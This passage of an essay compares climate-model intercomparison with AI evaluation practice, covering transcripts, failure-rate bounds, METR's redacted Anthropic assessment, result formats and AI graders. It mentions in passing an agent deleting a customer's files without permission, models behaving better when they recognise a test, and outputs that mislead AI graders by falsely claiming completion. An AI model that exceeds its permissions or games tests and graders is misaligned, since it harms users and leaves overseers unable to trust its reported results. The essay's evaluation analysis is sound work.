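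Their sample makes the problem look somewhat worse than it is, because it excluded papers that analysed only one or two models. Researchers who study so few models have the most time to look inside them, and Touzé-Peiffer and colleagues acknowledge that many single-model studies do connect results to parameterizations. The evidence supports only the narrower claim that scientists who compare many models at once rarely look inside them.

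Without open model output, which analysts lacked in the 1980s, many of the 280 papers would probably not have been written.

Outside analysis has also led to discoveries. Robert Cess and colleagues traced the disagreement over climate sensitivity to clouds without reading every group's code. The groups reported how much energy their simulated planets would gain and lose under clear skies. The models roughly agreed on this, so most of the disagreement had to come from the clouds. CMIP3 later added simulations of the climate since about 1860, which analysts could compare with the observational record to separate human influence from natural variation. Durack and colleagues credit this kind of coordination with helping build the consensus that human influence on the observed changes is "unequivocal".

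Outputs can therefore show where a problem lies if someone has saved the right ones, but only someone who can work on the model directly can fix it.

### What a transcript can and cannot establish

A transcript is good evidence of what an AI model did on one occasion. If it records an agent deleting a customer's files without permission, analysts don't need the model's weights to know that this can happen. They can also use transcripts to regrade answers under a different rule or discover that a task was faulty, as the government institutes did in their third joint test.

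Transcripts are much weaker evidence of why a model did something. Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The developer may withhold it or publish only a summary, and even the full text may omit whatever determined the answer. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5, and the public version of the evaluation left out some longer extracts of the model's reasoning. According to Sato, who worked on the evaluation, none of the redactions affected the conclusions.

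Developers have shown more of this reasoning to an outside evaluator under agreed conditions. *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, a Backlist repost of METR's announcement, describes how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models with access to their chains of thought. METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies then approved which confidential evidence METR could publish, but they had no editorial control.

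A transcript also can't show how a model would behave after further training. A model may refuse every request for help with a cyberattack, but somebody with its weights might be able to train the refusals away in an afternoon. To find out, testers have to retrain the model and test it again. Users of CMIP's archive have the same difficulty, because they can't change a parameter in somebody else's model and rerun it.

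### The arithmetic of rare failures

Even a large archive with no failures in it leaves room for rare ones. Suppose a model fails in a fraction *p* of runs, and each run is independent of the others. The chance of seeing no failures in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible after *n* clean runs, testers can set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

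p ≈ 3/n

After 1,000 runs without a failure, testers can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.3%. If the true rate were higher, they would have had less than a 5% chance of seeing no failures. But a model that fails 0.3% of the time and handles 10 million requests a day would fail 30,000 times a day. Testers would need 3 million runs without a failure to lower the bound to one in a million.

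The bound is also easy to set too low. If testers run 100 prompts ten times each, but failure depends mostly on the prompt, the 1,000 transcripts tell them little more than running each prompt once would, and the bound is closer to 3% than to 0.3%. If an AI judge notices only half of the failures, the bound doubles to 6/n. The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble ordinary use. This assumption fails if an attacker is searching for prompts that cause failures, or if the model behaves better because it recognises a test.

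Sharing results between developers gives a tighter bound on the average failure rate of their models, but not on the rate of each model. Suppose five developers each contribute 1,000 runs of their own model without a failure. Together, the 5,000 runs put the average failure rate of the five models below about 0.06%. But if the other four models never fail, the fifth could still have a failure rate of 0.3%, the bound already given by its own 1,000 runs.

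### What it costs to publish AI outputs

CMIP can publish nearly everything because conventional climate models are not trained on the archive and their output, such as a map of simulated rainfall, can't be used as a weapon. AI developers would have three problems that modelling centres don't.

A transcript contains the test question and often a correct answer. Once it is public, it can end up in the training data of later models, which spoils the question for future rounds.

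Rivals can also train their own models on the published outputs, a practice known as distillation. The risk depends on what the developer publishes. A few thousand answers from a model already on sale make little difference, because a rival can buy access and collect as many as it can pay for, though the terms of sale may forbid training on them. Full chains of thought, or long records of an unreleased agent doing difficult work, would help a rival more.

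Some outputs are dangerous in themselves, such as working attack code for a flaw that the software's makers have not yet fixed.

Publishing the transcripts a year later, once organisers have retired the questions and the flaws are fixed, would reduce all three problems. But outsiders would then be checking results for models that many customers no longer use. Delay also wouldn't help with instructions for making a pathogen, which would be just as dangerous a year later.

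Private test sets like AILuminate's protect the questions for longer, but outsiders can't check the grades. Organisers could partly make up for this by publishing a random tenth of the questions and answers after each round and replacing those questions. If the model runs on the developer's own computers, the developer may also be able to record the private questions.

The organisers could instead let vetted analysts read everything. Climate scientists have vetted proposals for analysing model output too. According to Durack and colleagues, a panel reviewed 38 of them before AMIP's second phase. Vetted analysts of AI transcripts could check scores and report patterns without releasing dangerous text. But whoever chooses the analysts might leave out the developers' harshest critics, and would probably turn away a student with an unusual idea, who could simply have registered for the CMIP3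 data.

Most transcripts are harmless, so it makes sense to publish those after a delay and keep the dangerous ones restricted to vetted people. Developers should not decide alone which transcripts are dangerous, because they could apply that label to one that is merely embarrassing.

### METR's redacted assessment of Anthropic

Some important questions about AI companies can't be answered from transcripts. One is how much AI is speeding up the development of its successors. Between August and October 2026, Anthropic gave METR confidential data on this. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of what it received, which included measurements from training, benchmark scores for internal models, forecasts for a future model and interviews with staff.

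*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. A figure as low as 1.3 or as high as 3 would not have surprised them. By their subjective estimate, AI accounted for roughly 80% of the increase by October.

Readers can check only part of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative for its conclusions about risk. METR had the right to reveal the existence of redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

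The benchmark scores are the main evidence that remains public. According to Brinsa, METR's main analysis found that the scores had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Under other assumptions about how hard the tasks were, the figure ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR thought most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well. A reader who has only the benchmarks therefore can't tell a slight acceleration from a near tripling. METR had other reasons for settling on a factor of about two, but some of them are redacted, as is some of the evidence that AI was the main cause.

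A shared evaluation could have helped with the benchmarks if Anthropic had run its internal models under a common protocol and released the transcripts. It would not have helped much in identifying the cause, because a transcript shows what a model can do, not how much AI helped to build it.

The assessment was still worth having. Anthropic's public risk report from August said that AI had sped up its research less than twofold. The confidential version, according to Brinsa, gave a central estimate slightly under 2 but called a figure above 2 plausible, which a reader of the public report could not have discovered. After reading the private version, METR concluded in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold by July, but agreed that their risk of causing a catastrophe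 was low.

### Arguments about deeper access

METR has criticised Anthropic despite having confidential access. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed a report on Claude Opus 4.6 after seeing five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version. In May, METR (2026) found in another review that an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the report relied on a staff survey with a small sample and imprecise questions.

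However, the terms of access vary a good deal. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on an internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed its publication but made no redactions. For the later assessment, Anthropic gave METR access to far more information and also made far more redactions. A developer that shares its most sensitive data with evaluators has more to remove before they publish.

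Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some of the company's information could help malicious users and some, such as details of computing and training, is commercially sensitive. Anthropic therefore gives METR access similar to an employee's, and METR publishes its conclusions. The aim is for evaluators to understand the company's systems about as well as the company does.

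In November, the British House of Commons committee on business and science requested METR's unredacted assessment. Anthropic refused on 4 December. Writing for the company in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) said that the missing details could accelerate other developers, and accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard to verify. The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day that a reason not to publish something does not justify withholding it from a committee that would read it in confidence. He asked for a copy by 11 December.

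Byrne has the better argument on this point. Confidential disclosure would help rivals only if the material leaked. That risk grows with each additional reader, but Anthropic already accepts it with METR. Mowshowitz would go further and have Congress subpoena the company, although he also thinks the redactions were worth accepting if METR could not have published otherwise. If a developer expects every confidential document to reach legislators, it may offer evaluators less next time.

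A developer can also refuse to give evaluators any access. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that Anthropic declined in September to submit its latest model to Britain's AI Security Institute. Unless a law requires supervised access, the developer decides each time whether to grant it. A modelling centre can also leave CMIP, but anyone who has downloaded its published output still has it.

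When evidence must stay secret, a second evaluator could provide some of the checking that an open archive allows. Two teams would receive the same confidential material and write down their conclusions before comparing them. METR's staff did not all agree about Anthropic's rate of progress, so another team might well have read the evidence differently. Readers still couldn't see the evidence, but they would know whether the conclusion depended on who had read it.

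## Standard formats for results

Outsiders can compare published outputs easily only if the outputs come in the same form. Durack and colleagues describe the archives of 1997 as holding tens of thousands of files from dozens of model configurations, in whatever format and vocabulary each centre had adopted. PCMDI had rewritten all of AMIP's data in its own format. CMIP now expects the centres to convert their own data, using a standard that climate scientists built up in layers over more than twenty years.

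### The layers of CMIP's standard

The bottom layer is the file format, netCDF (network Common Data Form), which dates from around 1990. A netCDF file stores data together with the variable's name, its units, such as kelvin, and the place and time each value applies to. Without that description, an analyst who found the number 288 couldn't tell whether it was a temperature, a day of the year or something else.

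NetCDF does not specify what to call each variable, so one centre could write "temp" where another wrote "T2m". The Climate and Forecast (CF) conventions address this with about 4,900 standard names, each a phrase such as "air_temperature" that identifies one physical quantity. Version 1.0, released in October 2003, merged and extended several earlier sets of rules. The conventions also cover how to record the edges of grid cells, and whether a value is an average, a maximum or a reading at one instant.

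CMIP adds controlled vocabularies, which are lists of permitted terms for things like experiments, models and institutions. A centre must write "historical", for example, not "20th-century run". Before CMIP6, different parts of the project's infrastructure kept their own copies of these lists, and the copies sometimes differed. CMIP6 replaced them with one reference set on GitHub that both people and programs can read.

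The next layer, the Data Reference Syntax, is a naming system introduced for CMIP5. It combines terms from the vocabularies into directory paths and file names, so no two files in the archive have the same name. Each file contains one variable, because most analysts want only a few variables and would otherwise have to download the rest.

Rewriting data to fit these rules was a burden for the centres, so PCMDI wrote the Climate Model Output Rewriter (CMOR) for CMIP3. It takes a centre's numbers, looks up the definition of each variable in a table and writes a file with the required names, units and labels. People call the process "CMORization" even when centres use other software.

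The rules have become stricter. For CMIP7, a centre must register its model and grids before publishing, and its files must pass automatic checks. CMIP (2026) warns centres that data that break the rules may disappear from the archive's search results.

### Reading a file name

A file from a British model in CMIP6 has this name:

`tas_Amon_UKESM1-0-LL_historical_r1i1p1f2_gn_185001-194912.nc`

| Piece | Meaning |
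|---|---|
| `tas` | Near-surface air temperature |
| `Amon` | The table of monthly atmospheric variables |
| `UKESM1-0-LL` | The model: UK Earth System Model, version 1.0, low resolution |
| `historical` | The experiment |
| `r1i1p1f2` | Run 1, initialisation 1, physics version 1, forcing variant 2 |
| `gn` | The model's own grid |
| `185001-194912` | January 1850 to December 1949 |
| `.nc` | A netCDF file |

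To find the same data from every model, an analyst replaces the model's name with an asterisk, which matches any text. In outline, a script to compare the models' temperatures looks like this:

```
for each file matching tas_Amon_*_historical_*.nc:
    read the variable "tas" and the area of each grid cell
    calculate the average over the globe for each year
    save it under the model's name
```

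The standard lets an analyst read data from 40 models with the same few lines of code, when they might otherwise need 40 different methods. The same code also works for a model that a centre adds next year.

Taylor, Troussellier and colleagues (2026) point out in *CMIP7 Global Attributes, Filenames, Directory Path, and CVs* that centres number their variants independently and that a 1 does not always mark a model's main run. Someone who searched only for `r1i1p1f1`, expecting it to be each model's main run, would miss the British file, whose label ends in 2.

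CMIP7 changes how variables are named. Tables such as `Amon` multiplied as CMIP6 grew to about 2,000 variables, and the table names were inconsistent. `Amon` indicated both the atmosphere and the frequency, but `day` indicated only the frequency. CMIP has therefore introduced "branded variables", which add a description of the sampling to the short name. Near-surface air temperature becomes `tas_tavg-h2m-hxy-u`. The four labels after `tas` mean a time average, at two metres above the ground, across latitude and longitude, with no areas masked out. The file name gives the frequency and region separately.

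The new names are longer but more systematic. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that any script written to interpret CMIP6 file names will therefore fail on CMIP7 files. To help, CMIP lists the old and new names of every variable side by side.

### Asking for more than the centres supply

CMIP also tells centres which variables to save from which experiments, in a list called the Data Request. The CMIP6 list was too long. Two or fewer groups supplied 562 of its 2,062 variables, so more than a quarter of the list was of little use for comparing models. No group supplied 185 of those 562, and the share of requested variables that nobody supplied rose from 4% in CMIP5 to 9% in CMIP6.

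The longer list brought in more data. The number of variables supplied by at least three groups rose from about 670 to 1,500, and Durack and colleagues consider the request largely successful. They partly blame the gaps on tight deadlines and on the size of the list, which no one person could review properly. Some variables were hard to produce, and centres did not find others interesting enough. The groups that supplied a rare variable anyway did extra work for little benefit, so Durack and colleagues recommend dropping such variables in advance.

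Long lists also make work for the volunteers who maintain the vocabulary. According to *CMIP7 Data Request* (Mackallah, Juckes and colleagues, 2026), CMIP6 needed 340 new CF standard names, and somebody had to propose and discuss each one separately. In a survey after CMIP6, some respondents complained of too many top-priority variables and others said important ones were missing.

The CMIP7 list is about as long, but it has a core of 135 variables. Centres should supply 97 of these from every experiment. The other 38 take up a lot of storage, so centres should supply them only where there is a clear reason. The request also has 46 "Opportunities", each explaining why somebody needs a particular set of variables from a particular set of experiments.

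### How AI testers record their results

The nearest AI counterpart to a self-describing file is probably the log from Inspect, UK AISI's free software for running evaluations. According to UK AISI's *inspect_ai.log*, the log has fields for the model, the task version, each question's identifier, the limits on tokens, time and cost, the scoring method and the exact code version. It can also contain the full conversation for each question and, if somebody later declares an answer invalid, a record of who did so and why. The software fills in most of this automatically, which is safer than relying on testers to remember it.

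UK AISI's *Log Files* explains that Inspect shows a count of refusals on screen during a run, but doesn't write them to the log as warnings unless the tester turns on that option.

Other popular test software uses different formats. HELM splits the output of each run across at least four files. EleutherAI's evaluation harness writes one file of scores and, if the tester wants them, separate files of individual answers. A program written for one format can't read the others. Climate data had the same problem before the CF conventions.

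Every Eval Ever is an attempt to give AI evaluation results a common format. The EvalEval Coalition, which brings together researchers from many institutions, launched the project in February 2026, according to its guide *Cross-post Every Eval Ever results to Hugging Face*. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) describes a common schema, a set of fields with rules for filling them in. The fields cover who ran the test, which model they used, the settings and the scores, and testers can attach the model's individual answers. Converters translate logs from Inspect, HELM and EleutherAI's harness into the schema, much as CMOR rewrites a climate modelling centre's output. By May 2026 the public collection covered 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks, from 31 source formats.

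Unlike CMIP, the project accepts incomplete records. Contributors must give the date the record was made, but the test date and the model's settings are optional. This lets the project include older results, but it leaves large gaps. The service that ran the model is missing or unknown in 98% of the rows. On average across the 31 formats, 23% of rows give the temperature setting. About 71% of the runs come from alphaXiv, a website built around research papers, so the gaps probably come more from what researchers leave out of papers than from any fault in the schema.

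The format has already helped expose errors. Batzner and colleagues reran three models on 14 HELM benchmarks, converted both sets of results and compared them answer by answer. On one benchmark, the two sets had no questions in common, although both came from the same recipe. A change in data-processing software had put the rows in a different order. On another, the official records for the model Pythia contained blank responses, which had scored zero. In the rerun, the model gave real answers and scored slightly higher.

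No standards body seems to have adopted a format for AI evaluation results. The Paris Call's signers promised a standardised format, but the Call does not specify it.

### One result written out in full

The next table shows the minimum that a record of one AI result should include, using an invented test of 200 problems.

| Field | Example | What readers can check |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Model X, release of 3 March | Whether the developer has since changed the model |
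| Date of the run | 12 March | Whether a known fault affected the service that day |
| Elicitation settings | Standard prompt, code tool, temperature 1.0, 1 million tokens | Whether a rival had the same help |
| Item identifiers | Problems 1 to 200, second edition | Whether two models faced the same problems |
| Attempts | Three per problem, only the first counts | Whether a later success earns credit |
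| Grader | Automatic tests, version 1.4 | Whether one score had a stricter grader |
| Refusals | 20 problems, counted as failures | Whether the model failed or declined |
| Uncertainty | Standard error of 3.5 points | Whether a gap could be due to chance |

Suppose Model X solves 120 of the problems on its first attempt and another 30 on its second or third. It refuses 20 problems every time and fails the remaining 30. Its score then depends on two of the fields:

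| | Refusals count as failures | Refusals left out |
|---|---|---|
| **First attempt only** | 120/200 = 60% | 120/180 = 67% |
| **Any of three attempts** | 150/200 = 75% | 150/180 = 83% |

All four scores come from the same 600 transcripts. If one website published 60% and another 83%, both under the test's name, readers would reasonably think the model had improved or somebody had made a mistake. An error bar would not help, because it allows for chance but not for a different way of counting. The standard error of the first score is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 200), or about 3.5 points, which gives a 95% range of roughly 53% to 67%. Anyone with the individual answers and the number of attempts could calculate all four scores.

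Real scores have also differed widely. Testers have reported both 63.7 and 48.8 for Meta's LLaMA 65B on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Batzner and colleagues attribute the gap to different test software. Epoch AI got a lower score than OpenAI for OpenAI's o3 on FrontierMath. As quoted in Business Ghana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower*, Epoch said OpenAI might have used better supporting software, more computing power, or a different set of problems (180 rather than Epoch's 290). ARC Prize, which had tested o3 before its release, said the public version was a different model. Records of the model version, settings and item identifiers would have resolved most of this uncertainty.

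Sometimes even the measure is ambiguous. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a text, is e^(L/N), where L is the total prediction error and N is the length of the text. Some testers count N in tokens and others in words. For Llama-2-7B, the same L gives a perplexity of 5.47 with tokens and 8.79 with words. For OPT-6.7B, the figures are 10.86 and 12.29, so no single factor converts one measure into the other. Climate scientists avoid this confusion with CF's standard names and units.

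Missing fields may matter less on simple tests. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reports that one model's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, ranged from 74% to 80% depending on the configuration. But when Epoch AI compared leading developers' own GPQA scores with its own, it found no significant differences. This suggests that developers aren't greatly exaggerating their scores, but the comparison could easily have missed a real difference of 5 points. GPQA Diamond has only 198 questions, so a score near 80% has a standard error of almost 3 points if the model answers each question once. For agents, the supporting software has a much larger effect, according to Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard*.

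### The case against standardising too early

AI testers still disagree about what a result should contain. The Every Eval Ever schema had only reached version 0.2.2 when Batzner and colleagues described it. In the EvalEval Coalition's *Review summary*, one reviewer asked how to record a result from several models working together and was told that this would have to wait for a more modular version. If a regulator had made the existing schema compulsory, developers would have had to describe a team of agents as if it were one model.

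The settings that matter also change over time. Sampling temperature was an obvious setting to record for early chatbots. In the Claw-Eval tests, Gemini 3.1 Pro's score rose by almost 24 points when testers raised its reasoning budget, a setting that a format designed a few years earlier might not have had a field for.

Climate scientists also started without a finished standard. AMIP began more than a decade before CF 1.0, so CF could be based on conventions that people had already tried. Even so, format changes in CMIP7 are breaking old scripts, and such changes disrupt more work as more people rely on a format.

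But if AI testers wait for agreement on everything, they will permanently lose information. A later analyst can recalculate a score under a new definition if the transcripts and settings still exist, but can't reconstruct a setting that nobody wrote down. I would therefore make the eight fields in the table and the transcripts compulsory for new tests, and leave everything else optional. Modelling groups didn't supply every variable CMIP6 requested, which is a good reason to keep the compulsory list that short. Every Eval Ever's design lets later versions of the schema add fields without rewriting old records.

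## Shared software for analysing results

A standard format lets one program read every model's output, but analysts still have to decide what to calculate, and two analysts can reach opposite conclusions from the same files.

Suppose two analysts want to know which of two models simulates temperature better. Both calculate the root mean square error by subtracting the observed temperature from the simulated one in each grid cell, squaring the differences, averaging the squares and taking the square root. Suppose also that the planet has only two cells, one on the equator and one at 60 degrees north. Model A is off by 1°C at the equator and 3°C in the north, while Model B is off by 2°C in both. On a regular grid of latitude and longitude, the northern cell covers half the area of the equatorial one. One analyst counts the cells equally, and the other weights them by area.

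| | Equal cells | Cells weighted by area |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | √((1 + 9)/2) = 2.24 | √((1 + 0.5 × 9)/1.5) = 1.91 |
| Model B | √((4 + 4)/2) = 2.00 | √((4 + 0.5 × 4)/1.5) = 2.00 |

The first analyst prefers Model B and the second prefers Model A. The second is right if the question is about the whole planet, but many other choices have no correct answer, such as which observations to use, which range of years to compare and how to move the model's data onto the observations' grid. Zehrung and colleagues processed the same runs in 32 ways and got noticeably different climate sensitivities for some models.

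Modelling centres each judged their own model in their own way. Hoffman, Hassler and colleagues (2026) write in *Rapid Evaluation Framework for the CMIP7 Assessment Fast Track* that the results often came too late for assessment reports, and that readers had to piece them together from many papers.

### Three packages

Climate scientists responded by sharing their analysis code as well as their data. Three free packages now do much of the routine work.

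| Package | Main subject | What it calculates | Main developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESMValTool | The whole climate system | Many diagnostics, from cloud effects to climate sensitivity | An open community, including Germany's aerospace centre and the Netherlands eScience Center |
| PCMDI Metrics Package (PMP) | Physical climate, especially the atmosphere | Hundreds of statistics on average climate, El Niño, monsoons and other patterns | PCMDI at Livermore |
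| ILAMB | Plants, soils and water on land | Scores for size, pattern, seasonal timing and trend | Oak Ridge National Laboratory, with land modellers elsewhere |

All three tools read model output and compare it with reference data, such as satellite measurements. ESMValTool can also repair some files that break the CF conventions. It saves a record of the data, software and calculations behind each result, so another analyst can trace a surprising number back to its source. Its reviewers check the science as well as the code before they accept a new diagnostic. The IPCC used it in several chapters of its Sixth Assessment Report.

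PMP comes with a database of statistics calculated for CMIP6 models, so a centre can compare its new model with them without downloading their output. It can also handle models that its developers did not have in mind. In *A PMP-inspired Evaluation Framework for Assessing Deep-Learning Earth System Models*, Pallotta, Duan and colleagues (2026) converted the output of four AI climate models to CMIP's format and analysed it with PMP. They had to leave some entries blank because one version of Google's NeuralGCM does not predict rainfall, and another, which does, completed no stable runs to the end of 2014.

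ILAMB's most unusual feature is that it tests relationships between variables. A model might simulate the right amount of plant growth only because two errors cancel out, such as a climate that is too warm and plants that respond too weakly to warmth. A map of plant growth would not reveal these errors, so ILAMB also checks whether growth varies with temperature in the model as it does in the observations. It combines its results into one score per variable, giving more weight to reliable observations and important processes. Users can change the weights, so two ILAMB scores are comparable only if the weights match.

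### Reading a coloured table of scores

Errors in temperature and rainfall have different units, so analysts can't put them in one table as they stand. A common solution is the relative error, which compares a model's error *E* with the median error of all the models:

relative error = (E − median E) / median E

If a model's temperature error is 1.2°C and the median error across models is 1.5°C, its relative error is (1.2 − 1.5)/1.5 = −0.2, which means its error is 20% smaller than the typical model's. A relative error of +0.2 would mean its error is 20% larger.

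Analysts often show these numbers as a grid of coloured squares, called a portrait diagram, with a row for each variable and a column for each model. They may split a square into triangles to show different seasons or sets of observations. In this invented example, blue would mark negative numbers and red positive ones.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | −0.2 | 0 | +0.2 |
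| Rainfall | +0.3 | 0 | −0.1 |
| Air pressure | 0 | −0.2 | +0.1 |

Each column shows one model's strengths and weaknesses, and each row shows how the models compare on one variable. Each model here does best on one variable. Model B has the lowest average, but someone planning flood defences might reasonably prefer Model C. Averaging also treats a 10% error in air pressure as being as important as a 10% error in rainfall, and no observation can establish that it is.

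The scores also depend on which models are in the table. The temperature errors behind the first row are 1.2, 1.5 and 1.8°C. If two poor models with errors of 2.4 and 2.5°C were added, the median would rise to 1.8°C and Model A's score would improve from −0.2 to −0.33, although Model A had not changed. Relative error is therefore a poor way to measure progress between generations of models.

The observations have errors too. In *Systematic Benchmarking of Climate Models*, Hassler, Hoffman and colleagues (2026) warn that a model's rank depends very strongly on the choice of dataset and metric, and that a model can match past observations and still give unreliable projections. Some climate researchers do rank models. *ClimateBench v2.0* (2026) has a leaderboard, though it keeps the code for thresholds and rankings separate from most of the diagnostic code.

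### The Rapid Evaluation Framework

During CMIP6, climate scientists hoped to evaluate each simulation automatically as soon as a centre published it. According to Hassler and colleagues, the obstacle was the quality of the files, not the technology. Every centre had agreed to the standard format, but some couldn't follow it fully, and even trivial deviations could stop the automatic analysis.

The Rapid Evaluation Framework (REF) is the second attempt. The first version, launched on 7 October 2025, covered CMIP6 models (CMIP, *Launch of the Rapid Evaluation Framework!*, 2025). A version ready for CMIP7 followed on 9 March 2026. When a centre publishes new output, the REF checks the files, identifies which diagnostics the data allow, runs the right package for each and posts the results on a public website. It records the datasets behind every result and uses that record to avoid repeating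 calculations unnecessarily.

The current version has 25 groups of diagnostics. The developers dropped three others, including one on heat stored in the ocean, because none of the packages had code for them. They designed this version for monthly averages, so it can't yet be used to evaluate how well a model simulates individual storms.

Many climate models produce two bands of heavy tropical rain where the real Pacific mostly has one. When developers combined the packages, they found that the packages measured this fault differently. Hoffman and colleagues report that in such cases the developers chose the method that needed the least computing and the fewest variables. Using one method makes the results comparable, but it doesn't show that the method is the best.

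The data checks are stricter than in CMIP6. CMIP won't let a centre publish files that fail any high-severity check. The REF's checks sometimes go further, and its public website can leave out or flag output that the framework can't process. The framework's quality checklist, *Climate* (2026), explains that the three packages have separate data requirements and that a centre must meet all of them for the REF to work fully. Centres can also run the REF privately before they publish, so they can find mistakes before thousands of people download the data.

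Six of the REF's 28 reference datasets stop more than five years before the CMIP7 historical runs end in 2021. Most of the diagnostics also ignore uncertainty in the observations, partly because data providers rarely describe it well enough.

So far the REF has been more useful for old models than for new ones. In April 2026, CMIP's *Scientists launch open-access framework to rapidly evaluate next-generation climate models* (2026) still described CMIP7 data as about to arrive, and the examples that Hoffman and colleagues published in August all use CMIP6 models. CMIP advises against drawing conclusions about CMIP7 models as a group until at least three centres have each supplied a model. Until there are more than 20 centres and 20 models, results will carry a warning that they are preliminary.

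### Doubts about the investment

Bjorn Stevens, a director of the Max Planck Institute for Meteorology in Hamburg, doubts that automated evaluation has been worth the money. Commenting in January 2025 on a draft of the history of CMIP by Durack and colleagues, he asked whether the considerable investment in evaluation tools, reprocessed satellite data and model documentation had been beneficial, and said its supporters had to demonstrate this and not just claim it. He saw little evidence that models had improved beyond what finer grids and gaming of the diagnostics could explain.

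The REF's developers make arguments that bear on Stevens's question, though he wrote before its launch and they were not replying to him directly. Their best argument is that the REF saves time. Evaluating a set of models could take months and require terabytes of downloads. Jared Lewis, who managed the team that built the REF, said in CMIP's announcement that ready-made results would have saved him months over his career. Hoffman and colleagues add that the results can help researchers who lack adequate computers or internet access. Helene Hewitt, who co-chairs the CMIP Panel and was a lead author of the IPCC's sixth report, recalled how much work the report's staff put into producing metrics and plots.

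The software saves time, but Stevens also asked whether CMIP leads to better models. Hassler and colleagues credit systematic evaluation with significant progress in model development, though they acknowledge that some old faults remain. But centres refined their grids over the same years as they improved their evaluation. To separate the two effects, someone would have to compare versions of a model with the same grid, or count the faults that centres fixed because a shared package revealed them. Until then, supporters have a good case that the software saves work, but a much weaker one that it improves models.

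### Separating the test from the scoring

A climate model and the software that evaluates it are separate programs, and different people usually run them. AI testers often use one program to send the questions, collect the answers and mark them. This work can be split between a runner, which gives tasks to a model and saves the transcripts, and a scorer, which reads the transcripts and marks them. Anyone with the transcripts can then mark them again.

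Suppose two models each answer 100 mathematics problems, and a scorer checks whether their answers match the text of an answer key. Model X scores 52 and Model Y scores 58. An analyst notices that the key gives one answer as "1/2" and that the scorer rejected "0.5". In total, the scorer rejected ten correct answers from Model X, which usually writes decimals, and one from Model Y. After the analyst fixes the scorer, Model X leads by 62 to 59. The correction takes minutes if the transcripts exist. Otherwise the developers have to run both models again, and they may have withdrawn one by then.

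Stored output lets climate scientists rescore old models without asking any centre to rerun them. When Pallotta and colleagues tested the AI climate models, they also recalculated the scores of a group of CMIP6 models, so that they could compare old and new models over the same years as far as possible.

Some new runs are still necessary because rescoring can't show what a model would have done with a different prompt or a larger budget. If a faulty scorer marked an agent's answer wrong during the original test and the agent tried again in response, correcting the score afterwards doesn't undo the error's effect on what the agent did next.

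A shared scorer could also help with transcripts that are too dangerous to publish. Hoffman and colleagues suggest that organisers of other climate comparisons could ask participants to run the REF themselves and send in the results instead of huge volumes of output. An AI developer could likewise run a public scorer on its restricted transcripts and publish only the scores. Outsiders would know how the developer calculated them, but would have to trust that it had included every transcript.

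### When the scorer is an AI model

A program can check whether a piece of code works, but it can't easily tell whether a long conversation contained harmful medical advice. People can, but they can't read millions of transcripts. Testers therefore use AI models as graders, which creates problems that don't arise with a formula such as root mean square error.

An AI grader may give the same transcript different marks on two occasions. If its developer updates or withdraws it, nobody can reproduce the old marks. It may come from one of the companies whose models are being tested, and may favour answers that resemble its own. It can also be misled by a confident but false statement in a transcript that the task is complete, a risk that doesn't arise when analysing a rainfall map from a climate model.

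Seah and colleagues' AI judges disagreed with human annotators on 15% to 41% of tasks, depending on the judge and the language. The judges were usually too lenient when they disagreed, so their errors only partly cancel out in an average and the score ends up too high.

Let *p* be the share of transcripts that people would pass. Suppose the grader passes a share *s* of those and also, wrongly, a share *f* of the transcripts that people would fail. The pass rate it reports is:

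q = ps + (1 − p)f

If p = 0.40, s = 0.95 and f = 0.30, then q = 0.38 + 0.18 = 0.56. The grader disagrees with people on 20% of the transcripts, well within the range that Seah and colleagues found, and raises the pass rate from 40% to 56%.

If people mark a sample of the transcripts, testers can estimate *s* and *f* and rearrange the equation to remove the error:

p = (q − f) / (s − f) = (0.56 − 0.30) / (0.95 − 0.30) = 0.40

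This works only if the grader's error rates are the same for every model. Suppose a second model also has a true pass rate of 40%, but writes so persuasively that the grader passes 40% of its failures. Its reported pass rate is 38% + 24% = 62%, so it appears to be 6 points ahead of the first model, though the two are equally good. Testers would need a separate human-marked sample for each model, and for each language, since the judges' error rates varied so much between languages.

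People would have to check fairly large samples. If they check 100 of the first model's failures, the estimate of *f* has a standard error of about 4.6 points, which by itself gives the corrected score a standard error of about 4 points. A gap of 3 points between two models would then mean little, even if the grader had marked a million transcripts.

Organisers could avoid one of these problems by choosing a grader with open weights and storing a copy with the transcripts. Analysts could later repeat the original marking and compare it with a better grader's. An open grader might be less accurate than the best private model, but researchers could still study its mistakes later.

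## Tuning to measurements and training to the test

Even error-free scoring can mislead if developers have adjusted their model to suit the test. Climate modellers call this adjustment tuning, and they can't avoid it. AI developers can raise a score in several ways without improving the ability it is meant to measure, and some AI models can recognise when they are being tested.

### How modellers tune a climate model

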